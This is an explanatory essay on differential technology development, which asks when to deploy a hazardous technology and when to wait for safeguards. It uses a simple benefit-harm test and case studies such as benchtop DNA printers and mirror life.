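# When to deploy a technology and when to wait for its safeguards

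## The idea of ordering technologies for safety

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technologies by having those that reduce risk arrive before those that raise it. Philosophers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) named the idea in 2002, and writers on technology policy have since taken it up. It bears on whether companies, regulators and funders should use a useful but hazardous new technology now, refuse it, or hold it back until a particular safeguard exists.

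European ships reached the Americas about three centuries before the first vaccine, and the diseases they carried killed vast numbers of people. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg imagines the same technologies arriving in the opposite order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks having them first would have prevented the great pandemics of the New World. The claim about pandemics is probably too strong, since a vaccine protects against one disease and someone would have had to carry the doses across and offer them. More tentatively, he suggests that if rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled other worlds before they could wreck this one, and nuclear war would then have carried a much smaller risk of extinction.

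### Three classes of technology

Order does not matter equally for everything. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a novel, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad, and nobody needs a theory of sequencing to see what to do about either. Solar power is a near-pure benefit: its hazards are small beside its benefits even without new safeguards, so delay mostly costs. The toxin is a near-pure hazard, because its harms outweigh its benefits even with the best safeguard in prospect. (A safeguard is any technology, institution or rule that cuts the harm another technology does.)

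The hard decisions concern safeguard-first technologies, which fall between these two classes and are worth deploying only once a particular safeguard exists. A cheap benchtop machine that prints DNA is a plausible example. It would save laboratories time and money, but unless it could screen orders before printing and block dangerous ones, it would also let a malicious buyer print part of a pathogen.

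No single author seems to have proposed sorting technologies into these three classes. The scheme condenses a literature that is mostly about speeding up some technologies and slowing down others. A technology's class depends on which safeguards are working at the time, so the DNA printer changes class when good screening arrives, even though nothing about printing DNA has changed.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can sort technologies this way with much confidence. He reports that well-informed people disagree about the same technology, some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. A missile shield protects cities, but it also weakens the other side's power to retaliate, which may make a first strike more tempting. Even a vaccine could serve offense if an army vaccinated itself and withheld the vaccine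 from its enemy. In the example of the sea voyages, the effect would likewise have depended on who held the doses. Nielsen grants that the direction is often clear for existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials. He worries about long-run forecasts and proposes regular re-evaluation by independent judges. Any test that classifies technologies therefore has to allow them to be reclassified.

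### From Bostrom's proposal to "risk-sensitive innovation"

Sandberg finds the impulse to order technologies for safety as early as the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern version begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which starts from the weakness of bans. Someone will almost certainly violate a ban on a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal to humanity if the technology is a self-replicating machine that survives in the wild. Bostrom argued that policy can still affect how fast various technologies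 develop, and perhaps the order in which people develop and implement them. He called his proposed policy differential technological development. It means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

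The same paper works through what is effectively a safeguard-first case. Suppose a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures to atomic precision. Destructive replicators will be much easier to build with it than any defence against them, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom proposed temporary but effective limits on the assembler's uses, rather than a ban, with thorough monitoring until reliable countermeasures were in place. States that refused to join would face pressure first, then force if that failed. Few people will accept the use of force on a forecast alone, but it does follow from his premise that one breach is enough to end everything, since the delay then has to bind everyone.

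Bostrom restated the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more capable than people. According to a university's argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, he advises slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies, whereas the 2002 definition used the word "implementation". The two differ in practice because a rule against implementation still allows a laboratory to study a technology that it may not yet release.

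*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to people who govern research and innovation. Sandberg, a co-author, states its principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Bostrom's definition sorts single technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, whereas the newer principle concerns how one technology affects the risk of another, across a whole portfolio. The model case is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by arriving in time to replace them.

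Sandbrink and colleagues present the idea only as a way to generate options, which other kinds of governance must then weigh. It can be used only if somebody can anticipate a technology's effects and somebody can shift its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the conditions and the finding under a new name. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) restates the aim for a period of very fast technical change and calls for developing and deploying technologies that favour protection and defence.

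### The technology completion conjecture

Some technologies may be better never built, but the usual reason for trying only to change their order is Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. It holds that, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with machines that were built long after they were first conceived. Leonardo drew a flying machine with an airscrew some centuries before helicopters existed. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Taken literally, the conjecture is false, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and a civilisation with finite time and matter will never build most of them. Sandberg calls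 this an uninteresting complaint. The important question is whether someone who wants a capability can obtain it, and that someone may be one person or a small group.

A probability argument called the unilateralist's curse supports the conjecture. Suppose a project would do net harm, any one of $n$ groups could carry it out alone, and each group, though well-meaning, has an independent chance $p$ of misjudging it as worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 92% for fifty groups with a 5% chance of error each. Groups can lower this chance by pooling their information or agreeing to abide by a common judgement, which is the case for coordination. But Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps safeguards, because a worthwhile defensive project needs only one funder to see its worth.

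Scientists often use something like the conjecture to argue that restraint is futile because somebody else will do the work if their funding is cut. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes Bostrom's reply from *Superintelligence*. He first notes that hardly anyone raises this objection when a government proposes to increase funding, though it would apply just as well. National self-interest might explain the difference. A technology might give a small benefit $B$ to the country that sponsors it and impose a larger harm $H$ on everybody. A sponsor who believes that $H$ will come regardless then has a reason to take $B$, even if the sponsor is largely altruistic.

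The weak point is the word "regardless". Even if the technology will certainly arrive, funding and regulation can change when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and these affect the size of $H$. An engineered virus, for example, does far less damage in a world that can make a vaccine within weeks than in one that needs years. The conjecture therefore shifts the debate from whether to have a technology to when to have it.

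Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock on a house, can be worth having even if it will not stop someone determined to get past it. Nielsen suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mainly by raising the cost of exploring them, so societies partly decide a technology's commercial potential. Sandberg treats the conjecture as a reason to coordinate efforts to stop it from coming true.

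Ordering technologies for safety assumes that a civilisation with all possible technologies at once would be safe, and that only some routes to that point are dangerous. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes this assumption explicit. If some weapon has no possible defence, no order of development leads to safety. Delay still gives people more time in that case, and technologies that are almost purely hazardous remain a problem for bans and policing.

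### Step risk and state risk

Waiting for a safeguard is itself dangerous if the world is unsafe in the meantime. Bostrom calls this kind of danger state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Living beside large nuclear arsenals is an example. Even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 9.5% over a century. He distinguishes state risk from step risk, the one-off risk of going through a transition, such as switching on a new kind of reactor for the first time.

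Delaying a technology can reduce its step risk if people use the time to prepare, but it also prolongs exposure to every state risk that the technology would have ended. Advanced AI is the standard example, because it might cause a catastrophe of its own and might also help to prevent others. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because, he argued, the world must face its dangers at some point anyway and it would shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would lengthen that period if it helped attackers more than defenders. By 2014 Bostrom was uneasy about fast progress in computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, a big reason was that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. The framework therefore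 favours neither speed nor delay until someone estimates the risks. Bostrom returned to the trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Sandberg divides protective technologies by how they reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. For example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in the 1960s with permissive action links, coded locks that reduce the risk of unauthorised use. A defensive technology leaves the hazard as it is and protects people from it. Mature quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so cryptographers are racing to put new encryption in place first. A substitute technology gives the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals do.

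The categories overlap. Sandberg classes seat belts and crumple zones as defence because the basic technology of the car stays the same, but a crumple zone is clearly a modification of the car. The categories still help people consider more options, since someone who thinks only of making a hazardous product safer may overlook a substitute that would make it unnecessary.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence in a lightly regulated world where many actors, including terrorists, have advanced AI, because defences would have to work in every relevant domain and against all weapons of mass destruction. This is a stronger objection to relying on defence alone than to developing any particular defence. The paper also accepts that faster defensive technology may avoid some of the risks.

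### Invention and deployment

So far "arrive" has covered both the first time somebody makes a technology work and its widespread use. The two can be far apart, as they were with smallpox inoculation. Chinese sources document the practice from 1549, and Sandberg notes that it may go back to the Song dynasty, several centuries earlier. If the earlier date is right, inoculation existed before Columbus sailed, but it did not make anyone in the Americas safer. Locks on nuclear weapons also existed before they were used effectively, though the gap was smaller. Military resentment delayed their installation for years after they became mandatory, and some officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

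A safeguard counts as having arrived only once it is deployed and working. Bostrom already made this point about nanotechnology, arguing that defences should be deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers.

For the hazard, either date may be the one that counts. Where a developer controls access, holding back deployment is enough, and research can go on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the timing for AI. Let $\tau_{\rm AI}$ be the typical interval between important capability changes that reach deployment, and $\tau_{\rm response}$ the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, changes come faster than responses. It does not follow that existing protection is inadequate, because current restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer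 may delay release until further controls are ready. Nor does it follow that matters are getting worse. For that, capability has to grow faster than control:

$$\frac{dC_{\rm AI}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\rm control}}{dt}$$

For some hazards, publishing the discovery amounts to deploying it, which leaves no time to add safeguards in between. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the result in the open literature. A rule about products comes too late for work like this, so the safeguard has to be in place before the research starts, or at least before the paper comes out.

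### Three meanings of "slower"

Calls to slow a technology down often combine aims that need different policies. Michael Aird distinguishes three of them in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*. Someone may want the technology to come after some other development, in small steps, or later.

If the aim is for the safeguard to come before the risky technology, the technology's arrival date matters only as a proxy for that order. Arrival in five years is as good as arrival in fifty if the safeguard is equally likely to come first. The natural policies are to speed up the safeguard and to tie the pace of the risky technology to it, slowing development when safety work falls behind. For example, a reader of Aird's essay suggests that it would be better for benchtop DNA printers to arrive after decent screening.

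Gradual development gives people warnings before the most dangerous stage, and time to work on the technology when they can already see what its final form will be. The same reader gives the example of gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population. People would want to watch early releases for a good while before making larger ones. Gradual development also needs transparency, because people can't pause after a jump in capability if they haven't noticed it.

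Delay is the bluntest of the three options. It allows more time for any useful work already under way, including work on laws and norms, which Aird excludes from ordering because he uses that term only for technologies. Human germline editing is an example, since many scientists have asked for a broad public conversation first. Aird describes delay as less targeted than a good ordering but also less brittle, because it does not depend on identifying the right safeguard in advance.

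The aims of delaying a technology, making its arrival gradual, and developing its safeguards first can conflict. If progress in AI software stalls while computer hardware keeps improving, a later breakthrough will have far more computing power available and may unfold more suddenly. A pause would then have delayed the technology but made its arrival less gradual. Whether it improved the ordering would depend on what the people building the safeguard did with the time.

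## Sorting a technology into one of three classes

Whether to delay a technology depends on its class, and five questions help to identify that class. What are the technology's uses and harms? Can people have the uses without the harms? When will the uses and the harms arrive? Can anyone undo the harms? What would a safeguard change?

The benchtop DNA printer is easy to classify. It gives laboratories cheap DNA but is dangerous in malicious hands. Selling only to reputable laboratories does not fully separate the use from the harm, because people steal and resell machines. The benefit starts on the day of delivery, whereas the harm may take years because it requires a buyer with both the wish and the skill to cause it. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread. Good screening would block the dangerous orders and leave nearly all ordinary work alone. The printer is a safeguard-first technology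 because the harm is grave and permanent, and screening would remove much of it.

Listing the harms is usually the difficult part. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and expected, and go to someone in particular, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and unexpected, and fall on everybody. Even an honest list made early will therefore probably leave out some harms. Interests can bias it further. The article describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries and similar resources, where nobody knows exactly how much exploitation is sustainable. They argue that political pressure leads people to resolve that uncertainty in favour of taking more. A company estimating the hazards of its own product is in much the same position, which is a reason to get at least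 one estimate from somebody with no stake in the answer.

People can sometimes answer the question about timing long in advance, because many technologies depend on a component that does not exist yet. Sandberg gives the example of Emmanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Anyone worried about aerial bombing could have followed the progress of engines.

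### A simple test

The answers can go into a rough test, which is an invented illustration rather than a result from the literature. Let $b$ be the technology's yearly benefit, $h$ its yearly harm without a safeguard, and $e$ the share of that harm that the best safeguard in prospect would remove. Then:

- deploy now if $b > h$;
- wait for the safeguard if $(1-e)h < b < h$;
- do not build if $b < (1-e)h$.

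Suppose that the benefit is 100 and the safeguard removes 60% of the harm.

| Yearly harm without the safeguard | Yearly harm with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | Deploy now |
| 150 | 60 | Wait |
| 400 | 160 | Do not build |

A technology with a harm of 150 loses 50 a year if people use it now and gains 40 a year once the safeguard works. One with a harm of 400 loses 60 a year even with the safeguard.

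Rearranging the inequality gives $e > 1 - b/h$, the condition a safeguard must meet to make a harmful technology worth having. With a benefit of 100, the safeguard must remove more than a third of the harm when the harm is 150, and more than three quarters when it is 400. "Do not build" therefore depends on the safeguards people can foresee as well as on the technology, and it no longer applies if a much better safeguard becomes foreseeable.

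The benefit $b$ should include only what the technology adds to the next best way of doing the same job. Advocates of a hazardous technology often count everything it could do, including what a safer method already does.

The test is also less precise than it looks. With these numbers, the verdict is "wait" for any harm between 100 and 250, a range whose top is only two and a half times its bottom. Well-informed people disagree about the harm of many new technologies by a factor of ten or more, so the test can't give them a single answer in those cases. They can still use it to identify which number they disagree about.

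A safeguard can still be worth adding to a technology classed as "deploy now". Where the harm is 20, a safeguard would save 12 a year, and people can usually add it while the technology is in use. But this assumes that a late safeguard works as well as an early one, and Sandberg cites a lesson from security engineering that protection should be built in from the start, because safety technologies that arrive late in a project often have little effect. Suppose that the harm is 90, and that deploying now would make the safeguard impossible to fit later. Deploying now would gain 10 a year indefinitely. Waiting five years would give up 50 in total and then gain 64 a year, which would make up for that loss within a year of the safeguard's arrival. The test therefore puts this technology in the wrong class, even though nothing catastrophic is involved.

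### Harm that nobody can undo

The test fails more seriously when the harm is irreversible, because a yearly figure leaves out the losses in later years. For example, a technology might have a benefit of 100 a year and a 0.1% chance each year of permanently destroying everything people value, which is worth 10,000 a year. Someone who counts only the year of the disaster will put the expected harm at 10 (0.1% of 10,000) and conclude that the technology should go ahead.

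But the disaster would also take away every later year. If people could otherwise expect another thousand years like this one, and those years count equally, the loss is 10 million and the expected harm is 10,000 a year. A safeguard that removed 60% of the risk would now be far from enough, but one that removed 99.5% would cut the expected harm to 50 a year and make the technology worth waiting for. Discounting the future would shrink these figures, but immediate use would break even only if the loss shrank a hundredfold.

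Smaller irreversible harms raise the same problem in a milder form. A long-lived pollutant released this year does damage for decades, so all of that damage belongs in this year's $h$. Waiting also keeps open a choice that deployment would close, and the test leaves out this option value. A verdict of "deploy now" is therefore safe only when people could withdraw the technology and repair most of the damage.

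### When people can foresee a hazard

Sorting a technology this way assumes that somebody can estimate the harm before it happens. Sandberg collects cases where people failed to do so. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied, "No, it will make war impossible." In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

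Maxim understood what his gun did but misjudged how armies and governments would respond to it, whereas the Soviet censors missed the military application itself. Both cases show that expertise and a strong motive to look for military uses don't guarantee a correct judgement. We can't infer from them how often people get such judgements wrong, because nobody retells the cases in which a censor correctly stopped a paper.

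Sandberg thinks foresight is easiest when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anybody built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible likewise carry an obvious risk of accident and misuse. Hazards are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from its precursors. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA, for example, suggests that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. And when a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can observe its effects in some places before it reaches the rest, which is how car safety developed.

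*Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes a new technology from a new way of causing harm. A novel factory process may still pollute by releasing a familiar substance, and chemists can work out where that substance will go without understanding much else about the process. Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the four decades before the article involved known mechanisms. The harder cases involve a causal mechanism that scientists have only just identified, or a risk, like that of Maxim's gun, that depends mainly on how people and institutions react. Hazards also tend to be hard to manage when a technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities.

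### Mirror life

Mirror life is a recent example of a technology that people have tried to classify before it exists. Many biological molecules can take either of two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality, or handedness. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The reversal matters because molecules interact by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to the way a left glove does not fit a right hand.

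At first the reversal looked like a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be self-contained and not affect other organisms. Industry could use mirror microbes that ordinary viruses could not infect.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same biological fact. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, 2024) argued that a bacterium that other organisms cannot attack might well spread among them. Several of the scientists had had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risks were large.

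Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems recognise invaders largely through the handedness of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that trigger some immune responses, and they do not reliably prompt the body to make antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would get in the same way and might multiply unchecked. In soil and water, they would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They would be short of nutrients with the right handedness, but some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness.

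Much of this remains untested, and the obvious test would be to build the organism, but researchers can check some of the steps without building it. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* indicate that existing antibiotics would bind less well to mirror bacteria, which fits the warning. However, simulated binding is limited evidence about how an infection would progress, and even more limited evidence about effects on an ecosystem.

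Mirror bacteria are a candidate for the near-pure hazard class, rather than merely a dangerous technology, because of what Adamala and colleagues concluded about safeguards. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Requiring several such nutrients would make escape less likely but still possible. Even a perfectly contained strain would give others a starting point, since removing the safeguards would be fairly easy once the organism existed. Mirror antibiotics, mirror viruses and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. In the simple test, $e$ is therefore small where $h$ is largest.

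The benefits are mostly separable from this hazard. Single mirror molecules do not reproduce, and they are attractive as drugs because ordinary enzymes cannot break them down, so they last a long time in the body. Mirror bacteria might be a good way to produce such molecules, but chemists can also make them directly. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They wanted to stop research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

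Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, drew the same line between mirror molecules and mirror organisms by another method. The two microbiologists used three questions they had earlier devised for risky experiments on pathogens: whether the work addresses a problem that needs solving to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether people with suitable expertise have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether the researchers can minimise its inherent risks. They judged that most mirror molecules largely meet these criteria but mirror organisms do not, since there are safer ways to make the molecules and it is unclear that anyone could make the organisms safe. They added that the highest level of laboratory containment would be impractical for making large quantities of a commercial product. The strictest safeguard would therefore remove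 most of the benefit along with the harm, a possibility that the $b$, $h$, $e$ test does not account for.

#### The dissent

The strongest published disagreement comes from Japan, where researchers developed the PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins without a living cell. A self-replicating mirror version of it is a plausible route to mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia there. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist, argued that mirror life would speed up the development of new drugs, long-lasting antibodies and materials such as mirror silk. More generally, he argued that people can easily imagine a technology's risks but come to understand its benefits only as it develops. Chikara Furusawa, who studies microbial evolution, thought the global threat might be relatively low, because mirror bacteria could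 not exchange genes with natural ones, and bacteria rarely make large evolutionary jumps without such exchanges. A strain that could not make its own biotin or tryptophan would probably die out in the wild before it evolved the ability.

Furusawa makes a good argument about the strain he describes, but Adamala and colleagues were worried about strains that can already make what they need, or that somebody has engineered to do so. Both can be right if the first mirror bacterium would be feeble and a later one might not be. The question then is whether anybody could stop the improvement. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist at the first symposium, defended work on fragile mirror artificial cells but conceded that there is always a risk of someone upgrading them.

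Most participants at that symposium saw no problem in creating mirror entities that people can control, such as fragile artificial cells, provided that laboratories contain them rigorously. This counts against any claim that scientists are unanimous, but it is weaker evidence about the hazard, because many of those present work in the field that a ban would restrict, and most of the researchers there resisted a red line that might include their own work. The signatories of the 2024 warning had a similar interest but argued against that interest, which makes their testimony somewhat more persuasive. One participant in Japan also suggested that a self-replicating mirror PURE system could deliver many of the benefits without full mirror life, which would further weaken the case for creating the organism.

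The danger of mirror life is also uncertain. Imperiale and Casadevall note that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of mirror-form glutamic acid, and that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies. The immune system is therefore not completely defenceless, although they would not want to rely on that response for survival. They also raise the possibility, for which they have no evidence, that some form of mirror life already exists among the microbes nobody has managed to culture. If so, the biosphere may be able to cope with it.

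#### Where the debate stands in late 2026

Nobody has created mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might do so in ten to thirty years, while one leading researcher at the Japanese symposia thought that even a century might be too short. The voluntary halt had held as of May, according to *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion piece in Mint. Some of the people best placed to build the organism have given it up. Adamala, for example, had been one of four lead investigators on a large American grant for mirror cell research, according to the same piece.

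Most recent proposals would turn this restraint into rules. In October, researchers at the National University of Singapore called for a ban on creating mirror organisms (*Scienziati a Singapore chiedono lo stop alla creazione di 'vita speculare'*, Alto Adige). *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, argues for global rules and the screening of DNA and RNA orders, again with an exception for useful mirror molecules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, 2026) advises the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are. It rejects the usual approach of adjusting the rules as evidence comes in, because there may be few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists, and afterwards it may be too late to prevent the harm.

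On present evidence, mirror bacteria belong among the near-pure hazards. The harm is uncertain but would be irreversible, the safeguards in prospect leave most of the hazard in place, and the organism adds little to what safer methods provide. If any of these changed, there would be reason to reconsider the classification, and Adamala and colleagues themselves acknowledged that compelling evidence of safety might emerge. Both sides want some of the same research. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and Kiga proposed much the same work, which doesn't require a mirror bacterium.

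### General-purpose technologies

Mirror biology as a whole would have been impossible to classify because it includes both promising drugs and a possible threat to most living things. The problem is much worse for technologies such as the internet, encryption and AI, which have an enormous number of uses, many unknown at the start. Sandberg expects attempts to order technologies for safety to work less well in these cases because the effects are unpredictable and the good ones are mixed with the bad.

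The remedy is to sort the uses instead. Take a technology with a total benefit of 100 and a total harm of 150, and a safeguard that removes 60% of each harm. Treated as a single thing, it should wait, and it will then gain 40 a year. But suppose that it has three uses:

| Use | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm now | Yearly harm with the safeguard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 5 | 2 | Deploy now |
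| Sensitive | 30 | 60 | 24 | Wait |
| Dangerous | 10 | 85 | 34 | Do not build |

Sorting by use would gain 55 a year immediately from the routine use, and 64 a year once the safeguard made the sensitive use worthwhile too. The single verdict would have needlessly delayed the routine use and then allowed the dangerous one.

These gains depend on someone being able to keep the uses apart. A hospital can control who operates a radiation machine and for what purpose, but once a cheap method is published, its author has little control over how it is used. If allowing one use in practice allows the others, an assessment should include the harms of all of them, even when the intended use is harmless. Inspectors also have to be able to recognise the line between uses. The line between a single mirror protein and a living mirror cell is clear, but a mirror artificial cell is close to that line, as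 Kiga's remark about upgrading suggests.

### Defaults when the class is unclear

Sometimes people have to act even though the five questions have not produced an answer. The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle offer opposite defaults for these cases. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in reply in 2004. Under his principle, those who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof and should count the benefits that would be lost.

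Critics of strong precaution note that it can forbid every option, including delay, because delay also harms people. Banning every drug that carries any unproven risk, for example, would leave sick people with the risks of their disease. The Rio version avoids this problem by referring to serious damage and cost-effective measures, but it gives less guidance as a result. The proactionary principle has the opposite weakness. It works well when evidence of harm arrives in time to act on, but badly when a catastrophe is the first clear evidence.

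The Collingridge dilemma, named after the historian of science David Collingridge, explains why neither a precautionary nor a proactionary default is satisfactory in general. Early in a technology's life, people don't know enough about its effects to control it well. By the time they do, businesses and users depend on it and resist control. Under a precautionary default, people have to decide when they know least, while under a proactionary default they put off deciding until the technology is hardest to control.

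The dilemma is real but often milder than Collingridge supposed. He regarded nuclear power as its clearest example, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes, because a small number of technically competent operators run the plants and each plant has several layers of protection. Chernobyl, by far the worst accident, killed about 35 people at the time, and the article puts the eventual deaths from radiation at about 4,000. That is less than a third of the 13,200 deaths it attributes to coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. The accident also forced people to leave their homes, but nuclear power's record is still far better than the dilemma would suggest. The record on ordinary pollution is more mixed. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which worked only to the extent that the damage was gradual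 and reversible.

These cases suggest choosing the default by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose a technology has a benefit of 100 a year and is equally likely to have a yearly harm of 20 or 400. If people deploy it and the harm is 400, they lose 300 a year until they withdraw it. If they hold it back and the harm is only 20, they lose 80 a year until tests show that it is safe, or 240 in total if the tests take three years. If people could notice the problem and withdraw the technology within six months, a mistaken deployment would lose them 150, and the proactionary default would be better. If commercial and political resistance delayed withdrawal for five years, they would lose 1,500, and the precautionary default would be much better. Even fast withdrawal comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

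Rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. Participants at the Japanese symposia gave the example of genetic modification, where they said restrictions have proved hard to remove. A precautionary default should therefore specify in advance what evidence would end it, just as a proactionary one needs a workable plan for withdrawal. People may not need to agree on a technology's class before taking the next step. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but disagree less about what would make it safer.

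## Choosing the safeguard and getting it ready in time

People who put a technology in the safeguard-first class must decide which safeguard to wait for. They usually have several options, such as modifying the technology, building a defence against it or looking for a substitute. If they choose poorly, they can wait indefinitely when another safeguard would have been ready in a few years.

### What makes a safeguard worth waiting for

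Sandberg judges safeguards by three conditions for when technology can fix a social problem. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson published them in Nature in December 2008. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they compared vaccination, which has made great progress against disease, with the teaching of reading, where no method has won lasting acceptance.

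The first condition is that the technology itself must do most of what is needed to solve the problem. A vaccine prevents disease almost by itself, so it succeeds even where the health system around it works badly. A method of teaching reading works only through training, incentives and organisations, which are much harder to improve. Sandberg takes this to mean that a safeguard should act directly on the harm. For example, if people fear a technology because its effects are permanent, a simple way to undo them would be a good safeguard.

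Second, people must be able to judge success by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, so doctors, schools, insurers and regulators can work towards the same end. Sandberg cites human enhancement as a case that doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree about what would count as a good result.

The last of the three conditions is that research should improve an existing standardised technical core. Vaccine researchers have built on the same basic method for more than two centuries. Entirely new tools may take too long or fail, and Sandberg adds that they may be too specialised to become widespread.

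He also wants a safeguard to spread easily, so that it is present wherever the hazard is, and to be safe itself. Some biologists hope to contain engineered organisms by giving them a genetic code that natural organisms can't use. But the developers would have to make sure that the altered code gave the organisms no advantage in the wild, a worry much like the one about mirror bacteria.

Screening for the benchtop DNA printer does well on the first three conditions. It stops a dangerous order before the machine prints anything. Testers can submit disguised pathogen sequences and count how many get through. Companies that sell DNA by post already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, so developers have a core to improve, although Sandberg expects them to need more than lists. Screening does worse on spread, because a machine sold without it may stay in use for years.

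Partial coverage matters more than it may seem. Let $q$ be the share of the harm that a safeguard removes where people use it, and $c$ the share of the hazard that it covers. If the gaps fall at random, the share of the total harm removed is

$$e = qc$$

Screening that runs on 80% of machines and removes 90% of the harm where it runs gives $e = 0.72$. In the simple test from the previous section, a technology with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 400 needs a safeguard that removes more than 75% of the harm, so this screening would not be enough. The formula suits accidents better than attacks, because a malicious buyer would look for an unscreened machine, which would probably make the true figure even lower.

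Sandberg also warns that people may prefer an appealing alternative that leaves the risk unchanged. For instance, a form on which buyers promise to use the printer responsibly would cost less than screening, and some sellers would probably consider it enough.

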